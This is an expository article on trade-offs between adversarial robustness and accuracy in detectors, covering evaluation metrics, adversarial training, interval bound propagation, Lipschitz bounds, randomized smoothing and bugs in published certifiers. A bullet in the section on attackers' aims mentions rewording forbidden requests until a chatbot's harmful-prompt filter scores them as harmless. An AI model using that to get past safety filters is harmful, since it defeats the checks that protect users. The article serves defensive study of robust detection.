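# Trade-offs between adversarial robustness and predictive performance in detectors

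## Detectors and the measures used to judge them

In machine learning, a detector is a model that scores each input and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Mail providers use detectors against spam, and security companies use them against malware. Newer detectors look for AI-generated pictures or harmful requests to a chatbot. Some of the people who supply the inputs want the detector to fail. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace the problem back more than twenty years, to a demonstration that spammers could get past a filter by padding a message with a few words common in legitimate email. Engineers can train a detector to withstand such tampering, but this often makes it perform worse on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

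At one extreme of this trade-off, a detector answers "harmless" to every input. No attacker can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust in the literal sense, but it is useless. The opposite extreme is as easy to reach. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) note in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* that if one loosens a threshold without limit, the detector ends up raising an alarm on everything. No change to a malicious input, however large, then gets it through, but accuracy on harmless inputs is zero. A claim of robustness therefore means little without some measure of detection beside it, and some of the usual measures barely show that a detector gives every input the same answer.

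### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$ and raises an alarm when $s(x) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. Inputs that should raise an alarm form the positive class, and all others form the negative class. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that do. Lowering $\tau$ can raise either rate but never reduce it. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly.

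Accuracy is misleading when positives are rare. In a set of 10,100 files, 100 of which are malware, a detector that always answers "harmless" is right about 10,000 files, an accuracy of 99.01%. A second detector, with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, catches 99 of the malicious files and clears 9,900 of the harmless ones. It is right about 9,999 files, an accuracy of 99.00%. The first detector therefore scores slightly higher, even though it catches no malware.

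The second detector also has a weakness, which Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) use to illustrate the base rate fallacy in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. With one positive for every hundred negatives, its seemingly excellent rates produce 100 false alarms for every 99 true ones, so an analyst who follows up the alarms wastes about half the effort. They also describe a failure that accuracy barely showed. They trained an Android malware detector on 10,000 benign apps from Google's store and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, then trained it again with malware from Google's store only. Accuracy fell from 0.994 to 0.980, while the TPR fell from 0.964 to 0.846. The first model had partly learned to recognize which store an app came from.

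The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC) avoids both the choice of threshold and the dependence on rarity. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold sweeps over all values, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Suppose two positives score 0.9 and 0.6, and three negatives score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six positive–negative pairs, and the positive scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give an equivalent form:

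$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t}\,[\text{FPR}(t)],$$

where the threshold $t$ takes the score of each positive in turn. In the example the FPR is 0 at a threshold of 0.9 and 1/3 at 0.6; the average is 1/6, and one minus that is 5/6 again.

This form shows why AUROC does not depend on how rare positives are. The thresholds come only from the positives, and the FPR is a share of the negatives, so copying every negative a hundred times leaves AUROC unchanged. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, checked this by simulating datasets of 10,000 instances with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. Over 1,000 repetitions, the typical AUROC of each simulated classifier stayed the same across the ratios. A constant detector ties on every pair and gets an AUROC of 0.5, the same as random guessing,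 even though its accuracy can be high when positives are rare.

AUROC does not measure the analyst's workload. Unlike AUROC, precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on how rare positives are. Richardson and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose precision falls from 0.87 to 0.39 when positives go from one in ten to one in a hundred, with TPR and FPR unchanged. A simulation in *Metrics reloaded* (2022) pairs an AUROC of 0.95 with an average precision, a summary of precision over all thresholds, of 0.32. Arp and colleagues recommend precision-based measures for rare events such as attacks. Richardson and colleagues reply that precision describes a classifier on one particular dataset, whereas AUROC describes the classifier. The two groups seem to have different tasks in mind, forecasting how many alarms a security team will face and comparing two detectors. A common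 compromise is to look only at the low-FPR end of the ROC curve. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026), for instance, judges a malware detector at three fixed false positive rates.

A good AUROC also does not guarantee a good threshold. In *RAID*, a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) measured an accuracy of 0.89 and an AUROC of 0.73 for one detector, and 0.81 and 0.91 for another. The second detector ranked the images better but had a worse threshold for that data.

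### What attackers want

Attackers' aims differ from one kind of detector to another.

- An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector guards a classifier against inputs unlike its training data, and the attacker alters an unfamiliar input until the classifier is confident about it. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use the classifier's confidence as the score, so in their case a low number is the warning sign.
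- With malware detectors, the attacker wants a malicious program to pass as benign, usually by adding harmless-looking content, because removing code might break the program.
- With detectors of AI-generated images, the attacker wants a synthetic picture to pass as a real one.
- Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to make a classifier err, and an attacker who faces a detector of such inputs needs an alteration that misleads the classifier without setting off the alarm.
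- With filters for harmful prompts, the attacker wants a forbidden request to reach a chatbot, and rewords it until the filter scores it as harmless.

In many of these settings, attackers try to cause only one kind of error. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a spammer tries to make spam look like ordinary mail, never the reverse, and they list malware detection, hate-speech removal and fraud detection as similar cases.

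### How much an attacker may change

An attacker who may change anything can replace a synthetic picture with a real photograph, and no detector should object to that. Robustness only makes sense relative to a limit. The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change that the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the individual numbers that make up the input, the two most common norms are

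$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The first, ℓ-infinity, looks only at the largest single change. The second, ℓ-2, is ordinary straight-line distance and adds all the changes up.

Digital images usually store each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Under an ℓ-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ-2 distance of about 13.9. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ-2 distance of only 1 but exceeds the ℓ-infinity budget by a factor of about 32. A detector that is robust under one norm can therefore be weak under the other.

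Small perturbations harm detectors much more when they are chosen deliberately than when they are random. Eddoubi and colleagues built perturbations using a group of detectors and tested them on a detector outside the group, with budgets of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255. On average, the attacks cut the held-out detector's AUROC by 65% to 87% of its clean value, while random noise within the same limits cut it by 10% to 16%. They decline to call their perturbations imperceptible, and the two larger budgets change the images measurably.

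Norms are better suited to measuring changes to images than changes to programs. Herzog and colleagues let the attacker add any amount of code from benign apps but not remove any existing code. This rule restricts the kind of change without limiting its size.

### Standard risk and robust risk

With a budget in place, two error rates follow. Let $f(x)$ be the detector's decision and $y$ the correct one. The standard risk is the chance of a wrong decision on an untouched input:

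$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y\}\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the inputs that the detector will meet. The robust risk puts the worst permitted change inside the average:

$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) \neq y\}\Big].$$

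For robust risk, a detector succeeds on an input only if its decision is correct at every point within the attacker's budget, including the original input. Robust risk can never be lower than standard risk, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) split robust risk into standard risk plus the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

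The second term is zero for a constant detector. On the 10,100 files above, the detector that always answers "harmless" has a standard risk and a robust risk of about 1% each, and very few working detectors could match that robust risk. Robust risk, like accuracy, is insensitive to errors on rare positives. Definitions sometimes need an extra clause to prevent useless detectors from scoring well. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) studies classifiers that may reject an input and counts rejecting an untouched input as an error, since otherwise a defence that rejected everything would appear perfect.

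### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make a loss $L$ small on average; the loss is a smooth penalty that stands in for the all-or-nothing error above. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form by nesting one optimisation inside another:

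$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change that most increases the current model's loss. The defender chooses parameters in the outer minimization to keep this worst-case loss low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the budget, moves every input value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back inside the budget if it has left, and repeats. Training then uses the altered inputs in place of the originals. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their best model was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on each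 of several images. The resulting losses clustered tightly, which suggested that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they conceded that isolated points with higher loss might still exist.

Certified training approaches the same maximum from the other side. Instead of searching for a damaging change, it computes a number that the loss provably cannot exceed anywhere within the budget, and trains the model to make that number small. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the two methods as under- and over-approximations of one quantity:

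$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{bound}}.$$

The leading methods compute the bound with interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes lower and upper limits through the network layer by layer. These limits are loose, and networks trained this way generally perform far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones.

Both methods protect only against the changes they were set up to cover. Li and colleagues attacked a Windows malware detector with PGD on its numerical input features and with a tool that rewires a program's control flow without changing what the program does. Against the undefended detector, PGD succeeded every time and the rewiring tool succeeded in 13% of cases. Adversarial training against PGD cut PGD's success rate to 3.2% at best, but gave no protection against the rewiring tool.

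### No attack found, and no attack possible

A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, whereas a proof covers every change within the budget, including those that no one has thought of. A detector that withstands one attack can still fail badly against another. In the tests by Eddoubi and colleagues, a detector with a clean AUROC of 0.99 still scored 0.93 on images that an attacker had optimised against detectors of a different design, with a budget of 16/255. When the attacker optimised against that detector directly, with the same budget, its AUROC fell to 0.00. It could fall below 0.5 because the attack altered real images as well as synthetic ones, which reversed the ranking. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore present their benchmark as a one-way test, in which failure shows that a detector is weak but success does not prove that it is robust.

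Even under direct attack, a weak detector can easily appear robust. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a network's output is sometimes completely flat around unfamiliar inputs, which leaves a gradient-based search with no direction to follow. They therefore reported one AUROC after the strongest attack they could mount and another computed from proven bounds. One of their models, a classifier of house-number digits with adversarial training on unfamiliar images, had to tell digits from everyday photographs. Its AUROC was 0.994 under attack, but its guaranteed AUROC was 0. The zero does not mean that a successful attack exists, because the bounds for that network may be too loose to prove anything. The model's true worst case could lie almost anywhere between the two numbers. A second model, which they trained on the bounds themselves, scored 0.977 under attack with 0.973 guaranteed, so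 its worst case is known to within about half a percentage point.

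## What a robustness certificate at one input proves

Proven bounds like these come from certificates, and a certificate concerns one input at a time. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define the property that it proves. A model $F$ is locally robust at $x$ if

$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; F(x') = F(x) \quad \text{for every input } x'.$$

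For a detector, $F(x)$ is either "alarm" or "no alarm", so a certificate at $x$ proves that no change within the budget switches the alarm on or off. The definition only compares the decision at $x$ with the decisions around it, so a certificate doesn't show whether the decision is correct or how the detector behaves on inputs outside the budget.

A certifier is a procedure that returns "yes" when it has proved local robustness and "no" otherwise. A sound certifier never returns a false "yes", and a complete one never returns a false "no" either. Complete certification is slow because deciding local robustness is NP-complete for deep networks. Mangal and colleagues cite tools that needed up to five minutes per input to settle 80% of cases on a small network. Most practical certifiers are therefore sound but incomplete, so a "no" from them may mean only that they failed to find a proof.

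Proof is worth the effort because attacks can miss adversarial examples even on small networks. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight for which projected gradient descent, with 200 steps and 10 restarts, failed to find an adversarial example. Exhaustive search then found a change within the same perturbation budget that made the network classify the eight as a two.

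Certificates on a test set support claims about future inputs only through statistical inference. Suppose a model classifies 6,000 of 10,000 test inputs correctly and with a certificate. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then implies with 95% confidence that the share of future inputs classified correctly and with a certificate is at least 58.8%. Mangal and colleagues prove that accuracy under any attack within the budget is at least this share, provided that future inputs come from the same source as the test set and the true label never changes within the budget.

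### Interval bound propagation

Consider a detector with two inputs, one hidden layer of two units and a single score:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2.$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$, called a ReLU, is the usual nonlinear step in such networks. The detector raises an alarm when the score $s$ is at least 0. At the input $(1, 0.5)$, the hidden units are 1.5 and 0.5, so the score is 1 and the detector raises an alarm.

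Now let an attacker change each input by up to 0.2. Interval bound propagation (IBP) follows the possible values through the network:

- $x_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7.
- Their sum lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and their difference between 0.1 and 0.9. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them alone.
- The score lies between 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8.

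The lower limit is above zero, so no attack within the budget can silence the alarm. With a budget of 0.3, the same steps give a sum between 0.9 and 2.1 and a difference between −0.1 and 1.1. The ReLU raises the difference's lower limit to 0. The score's lower limit is then 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, so IBP can't prove that the alarm is safe. It is safe, though, because the lowest score an attacker can actually reach is 0.4.

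The gap arises because IBP keeps a separate range for each number and does not record how the numbers depend on one another. The lowest $h_1$ requires $x_1 = 0.7$ and the highest $h_2$ requires $x_1 = 1.3$, and no single input has both. The true minimum of the score is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, whereas the IBP limit is $1 - 4\varepsilon$. The alarm therefore withstands budgets up to 0.5, but IBP certifies it only up to 0.25.

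Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, trace this looseness to IBP taking absolute values before multiplying the weight matrices. In a two-layer network with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and no ReLUs, the true half-width of the output range is $|W_2 W_1|\,\varepsilon$, where the bars denote the absolute value of each entry and $\varepsilon$ is a vector with the budget in every entry. IBP computes $|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\varepsilon$ instead, so positive and negative weights no longer cancel. They call the ratio of the true half-width to IBP's half-width tightness; in the example it is one half. They prove that in randomly initialised networks without ReLUs, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. IBP is therefore nearly useless on a large network not trained for it. Training on the bounds makes them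 much tighter but reduces accuracy.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is fast and deterministic. At each linear layer, it multiplies the midpoints of the input ranges by the weights and the half-widths by the weights' absolute values, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

IBP also bounds the score itself, which is more useful to a detector than a fixed decision. The limit of 0.2 above holds for any threshold up to 0.2. Bitterwolf and colleagues use such bounds for unfamiliar inputs. They gave a photograph of a chimpanzee to a classifier trained on ten other classes, and proved that its confidence stays below 22.7% as long as an attacker changes each colour value by no more than 0.01. A completely uncertain classifier would give each of the ten classes 10%.

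### The Lipschitz bound

A second method limits how fast the score can change. A number $K$ is a Lipschitz constant of the score if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the score by more than $Kd$. An attacker who wants to bring the score down to the threshold $\tau$ must then cover a distance of at least

$$R = \frac{s(x) - \tau}{K},$$

the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) derive $K$ layer by layer in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. A weight matrix stretches distances by at most its operator norm, and a ReLU never increases them, so the product of the norms is a valid $K$. For a classifier with several classes, they apply the same reasoning to the difference between the winning class's score and each other class's score.

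In the small detector, the hidden layer stretches ℓ-2 distances by $\sqrt{2}$ and the output weights $(1, -1)$ contribute another factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so $K = 2$. At $(1, 0.5)$ the certified radius is 1/2, which is exact because lowering $x_2$ by 0.5 brings the score to zero. At $(0.5, 1)$ the score is 1.5, so the certified radius is 0.75, although the real distance to the decision boundary is 1. The bound is smaller than the real distance because $K$ is set by the steepest part of the function, and the score is less steep near $(0.5, 1)$.

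In deep networks, the looseness of each layer's bound multiplies with that of the next, so good results depend on architectures built for certification. Mangal and colleagues note that the standard attention layers of modern language models have no finite Lipschitz constant. Even so, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained models of one to two billion parameters with deterministic certificates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

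Most of the computation happens before deployment. Tobler and colleagues' program took 17 minutes to compute the constants for a small classifier of handwritten digits and 19 hours for a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs. After that, certifying an input takes little more than a subtraction and a comparison for each class.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify $x$, one adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to it many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy, and lets $g$ return the most frequent answer. If that answer has probability $p_A > 1/2$ under the noise, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ-2 distance of

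$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst $f$ that is consistent with $p_A$. Suppose the attacker shifts the input by $\delta$. The most fragile $f$ turns out to have a flat decision boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with a fraction $p_A$ of the noise on the winning side. The shift moves the whole cloud of noise towards that boundary and cuts the winning probability to

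$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ alone. A particular network may of course be more robust than the worst case, so the bound can still be loose for it.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate is probabilistic. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each input and calculated a lower bound for $p_A$ that has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needed 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. However, the prediction procedure abstains when the vote among the copies is close, and an attacker can push inputs towards such ties.

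Noise also reduces accuracy. The ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of clean images with $\sigma = 0.25$ and on 44% with $\sigma = 1$, the noise level best suited to certifying the largest radii. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier $g$, so an operator who deploys the base network without the noise has no certificate.

### Constant answers and wrong answers

All three methods give a constant detector the best possible result. If every weight is zero, the IBP ranges shrink to a point at the first layer. The Lipschitz constant is zero, so any positive margin yields an infinite radius. Under smoothing, $p_A$ is 1 and the theoretical radius is again infinite, but sampling limits the provable radius to about $3.8\sigma$ even when all 100,000 copies agree. These results are correct because a constant detector's decision cannot change, but they mean that summaries such as the average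 certified radius need careful handling.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a classifier that ignores its input and randomly picks the same class 75% of the time. The smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of $0.67\sigma$. They use this example to argue more generally that a certifier may certify a wrong prediction as readily as a correct one.

Attackers can exploit this. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius around the altered input within which the classifier is certified to keep predicting the wrong class. An operator who saw only the altered input and its certificate would see no sign of the attack. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not show whether someone has tampered with an input.

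Mangal and colleagues prove that an input that passes the check at budget $\varepsilon$ is not an adversarial example, which appears to contradict the previous result. Both results can hold because the outcome depends on how far the attacker moved the input. Suppose an altered picture has a certified radius of 0.5. If the attacker could move it by at most 0.5, the original lies inside the certified ball and received the same decision, so the attack did not change the decision. If the attacker moved it by 2, the original may lie far outside the ball, and the certificate applies to the decision the attacker induced. Their theorem assumes the first case, and no certificate can establish that assumption. Even in that case, a picture that the model misjudged before the attack remains misjudged.

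### When the true label changes inside the ball

A certificate can also be valid for a budget so large that some inputs within it should get a different decision. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied such cases with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They use the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for a small change that alters the true label but not the model's answer.

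The researchers used a published classifier whose makers had proved that it kept the correct label on 87% of test digits under any ℓ-infinity change of up to 0.4. A change of this size can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.6, which leaves little of the original contrast. For each of 100 test images, an algorithm looked for the nearest digit of a different class and moved the image towards it within this limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor, and 40 people labelled the results.

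The classifier gave the original label on 96% of the automatic examples, as expected from its certificate. But people no longer saw the original digit in many of them, and the classifier agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the handmade examples it agreed on 12%, about chance level. Although the proof was correct, the 87% was not the accuracy a user would care about.

More robust models generally did worse on this test. Among the automatically generated examples at budget 0.4 that had changed the human label, an undefended network matched the new human label on 51%, while one of the robust models matched it on 8%. Training against larger budgets made models steadily more vulnerable. Rotating and shifting the training images helped, but not enough to match the undefended network's performance.

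A smaller budget only partly solves this problem, because distance in pixel values does not match what people see. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same ℓ-2 size to the original, and the noise was barely visible. A detector should react to the first change and ignore the second, but no single ℓ-2 budget can separate them because they are the same size. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that constructing a distance that always agrees with the true labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

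*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a linear model to explain why the two failures need separate tests. The largest singular value of the model's matrix limits how far a small change can move the output. The smallest singular value and the null space determine which changes move it little or not at all. In general, a model can do well on one of these properties and badly on the other. The three certification methods address only how far a small change can move the output.

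### Errors in the certifier itself

The proofs so far concern mathematical functions, but a certifier is a program and can have bugs. Tobler and colleagues found that a published Lipschitz-based certifier by Klas Leino and others sometimes certified inputs that were not robust. The program was supposed to compare the winning class with all the others, but it left out every class whose score equalled the winner's. When all the scores were equal, it had nothing to compare and certified the input for any budget.

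This mistake is most serious at a tie, because the slightest change to an input on the decision boundary can flip its predicted class. An attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for three image classifiers. The mistake also matters for a constant model that gives every class the same score everywhere. Its margin is zero, so the correct test certifies no input, but the faulty program would have certified every input.

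A second bug made the Lipschitz constants too small for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which left the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The program then reported that 98.42% of test digits were correct and robust at an ℓ-2 budget of 1.58. They found successful attacks on 8,682 of the 10,000 digits, and the program had certified all 8,682. A third flaw was that rounding turned the computed constant into zero when the weights were extremely small.

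Their replacement uses exact fractions, and its code has a machine-checked proof. On an ordinary digit classifier, it confirmed 95.40% of the test set as correct and robust at a budget of 0.3, only 0.01 percentage points below the old program's figure. The old program's bugs therefore have little effect on models built in good faith, but they matter a great deal when an attacker supplies the model or the input. The proof still doesn't cover the rounding in real networks, because it assumes that the network computes with exact numbers.

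### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen and colleagues fear that certified robustness may provide "more security theater than actual security". Users who hear "guarantee" may drop other precautions, although the guarantee covers only one norm and one radius. On a 256 by 256 pixel colour image, an ℓ-2 radius of 1 covers every ℓ-infinity change only up to about 0.6/255. Rotations and shifts may fall outside the radius. Attackers can even use certificates to learn where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues would show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

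Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers do not keep their changes within a norm bound, and that certified defences have seen little practical use. They defend the research by arguing that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement, since a model without it will hardly withstand cleverer attacks. They also doubt that anyone can define "means the same to a person" precisely enough to prove theorems about it. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool that network too. Norms do permit proofs, and researchers have extended the methods to rotations by limiting the angle. Within its limits, a proof also ends the cycle in which each new attack breaks the last defence.

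The two groups disagree about how useful a small guarantee is to someone facing a determined attacker, but hardly at all about the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues argue that partial protection may be worse than none, because false confidence may do more harm than the protection prevents. This is plausible, but they don't measure how users behave. For detectors, the usefulness of a guarantee depends heavily on the attack, because a norm budget describes faint noise on a synthetic picture far better than it describes code added to malware.

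### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

Smoothing suits large models but needs thousands of runs per input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, proposed replacing most of that computation with a proxy that adds noise to the input once, runs the model, and accepts the prediction if the model's score exceeds a cutoff. Some accepted predictions will be wrong, but the method limits how often the proxy accepts an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped.

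The cutoff comes from a few hundred unlabelled inputs. The operator runs the expensive certifier on each of them, because only those that fail it can lead to a false approval. If the proxy approves $m$ of the failures among $n$ inputs, the operator picks the lowest cutoff for which

$$\frac{1 + m}{n + 1} \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of false approvals and $r$ is the attacker's ℓ-2 budget. The right-hand side uses the smoothing formula again to tighten the target and allow for the attack. With $\alpha = 5\%$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.14$, it equals 2.7%, so the proxy may approve at most 12 failures among 500 inputs. At $r = 0.75$ it drops to 0.08%, which is too low to establish with 500 inputs even if the proxy approves no failures. Zargarbashi and colleagues reach such radii only by sampling more heavily during calibration.

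On ImageNet at $r = 0.14$, full smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs each. The proxy approved 56% with 51 runs each (50 to choose the label and one to certify it). Its measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. If only correct predictions count, smoothing certified 56% of images and the proxy approved 49%. The largest LipNeXt model reaches 41% with a single run, but its guarantee holds for each image separately. At $r = 0.5$, the proxy approved 29% of images and smoothing certified 55%.

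The proxy's guarantee holds on average over future inputs and calibration sets, not for any particular input or class. It assumes that the attacker cannot influence which clean inputs arrive. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy for tasks that can tolerate a bounded error rate, such as auditing large datasets, or as a first check before the full certificate.

Detectors of rare threats fit these conditions badly. Of the 10,100 files in the earlier set, 100 were malware. If attackers disguised all 100 and the proxy approved every one as harmless, the false approval rate would be about 1%, well within a 5% limit.

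## How certificates enter accuracy, average radius and AUROC

A certificate covers one input, so comparing two detectors means combining the certificates of a whole test set into a few metrics. The usual metrics are certified accuracy, average certified radius, and versions of AUROC that use scores under attack or proven bounds on scores. A constant detector, which gives every input the same output, is a good check on each metric. If the constant detector scores well, a high value of that metric doesn't show that a detector can detect anything.

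### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test inputs that a detector classifies correctly and with a certified radius $R(x)$ of at least $r$. For a test set $S$ and a detector $g$,

$$\text{CA}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbf{1}\{g(x) = y \ \text{and}\ R(x) \ge r\}.$$

Certified accuracy counts a wrong decision as a failure, however large its certified radius. It also counts a correct decision without a proof of robustness as a failure, so it can understate a model's true robustness, as *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) notes.

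A constant detector, which gives every file the same label, has a certified accuracy equal to that class's share of the files at every radius the certifier can prove. On the 10,100 files from earlier, 100 of them malware, always answering "harmless" gives a certified accuracy of 99.01%. Suppose a working detector, at some radius, is correct with a certificate on 9,700 of the harmless files and 60 of the malicious ones. Its certified accuracy is 9,760/10,100, or 96.6%, lower than that of the constant detector, which catches no malware. Averaging the certified accuracies of the two classes gives the working detector 78.5% and the constant one 50%.

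*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) averages over classes in this way. In Li's detector, a language model reads the features of a network connection as text and classifies the traffic as normal or as a type of attack. The smoothing adds noise only to features that a remote attacker can set, such as packet sizes. Li tested 40 connections per class where the data allowed. A detector that always gives the same answer then scores 25% with four classes and 33% with three, regardless of how common normal traffic is on a real network.

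Li argues that a classifier that always predicts the majority class can't get a high certified accuracy, because predictions must be correct as well as certified to count. This holds for Li's test sets only because the classes are about equally large. In traffic with natural proportions, a classifier that always predicted "normal" would be correct almost every time, so its certified accuracy would be high.

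Li also calls 25% and 33% random baselines, although random guessing would score lower. If a model guesses at random among three classes for each noisy copy, no class gets more than half of the votes and smoothing certifies nothing. A model that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of one third on three equally sized classes. When strong noise covered all the features, one of Li's models had a certified accuracy of 33% at radii of both 0.05 and 0.15. It probably predicted one class for almost every input, though only a breakdown by class could confirm this. When noise of the same strength covered only the attacker's features, the model reached 100% at both radii.

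Two of Li's secondary measures would not reveal that a detector is constant, because a constant detector gets the best possible score on both. The first is the rate at which the smoothed model abstains, which is zero for a constant detector. The second is the median certified radius of the inputs on which the model does not abstain. With 200 noisy copies per input, no certified radius can exceed about $1.83\sigma$, and a constant detector reaches that limit on every input. The median input of Li's 100% model also reaches it.

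The radius also has to cover the changes an attacker can make. Li assumes that an attacker can change each of 14 features by up to 0.05, which allows an ℓ-2 distance of up to $0.05\sqrt{14} \approx 0.19$. One model's certified accuracy was 76% at an ℓ-2 radius of 0.05, but 69% at the radius that covers this attacker.

Averages over classes can still hide a weak class. *GF-Score* (2026) breaks certified robustness down by class for 17 models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. "Cat" was the least robust class in 13 of the models, and "automobile" was the most robust in 10. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) proposes a training method to raise the certified accuracy of the worst class. A detector that always outputs the same class scores zero on that measure, because it is wrong about every member of the other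 classes.

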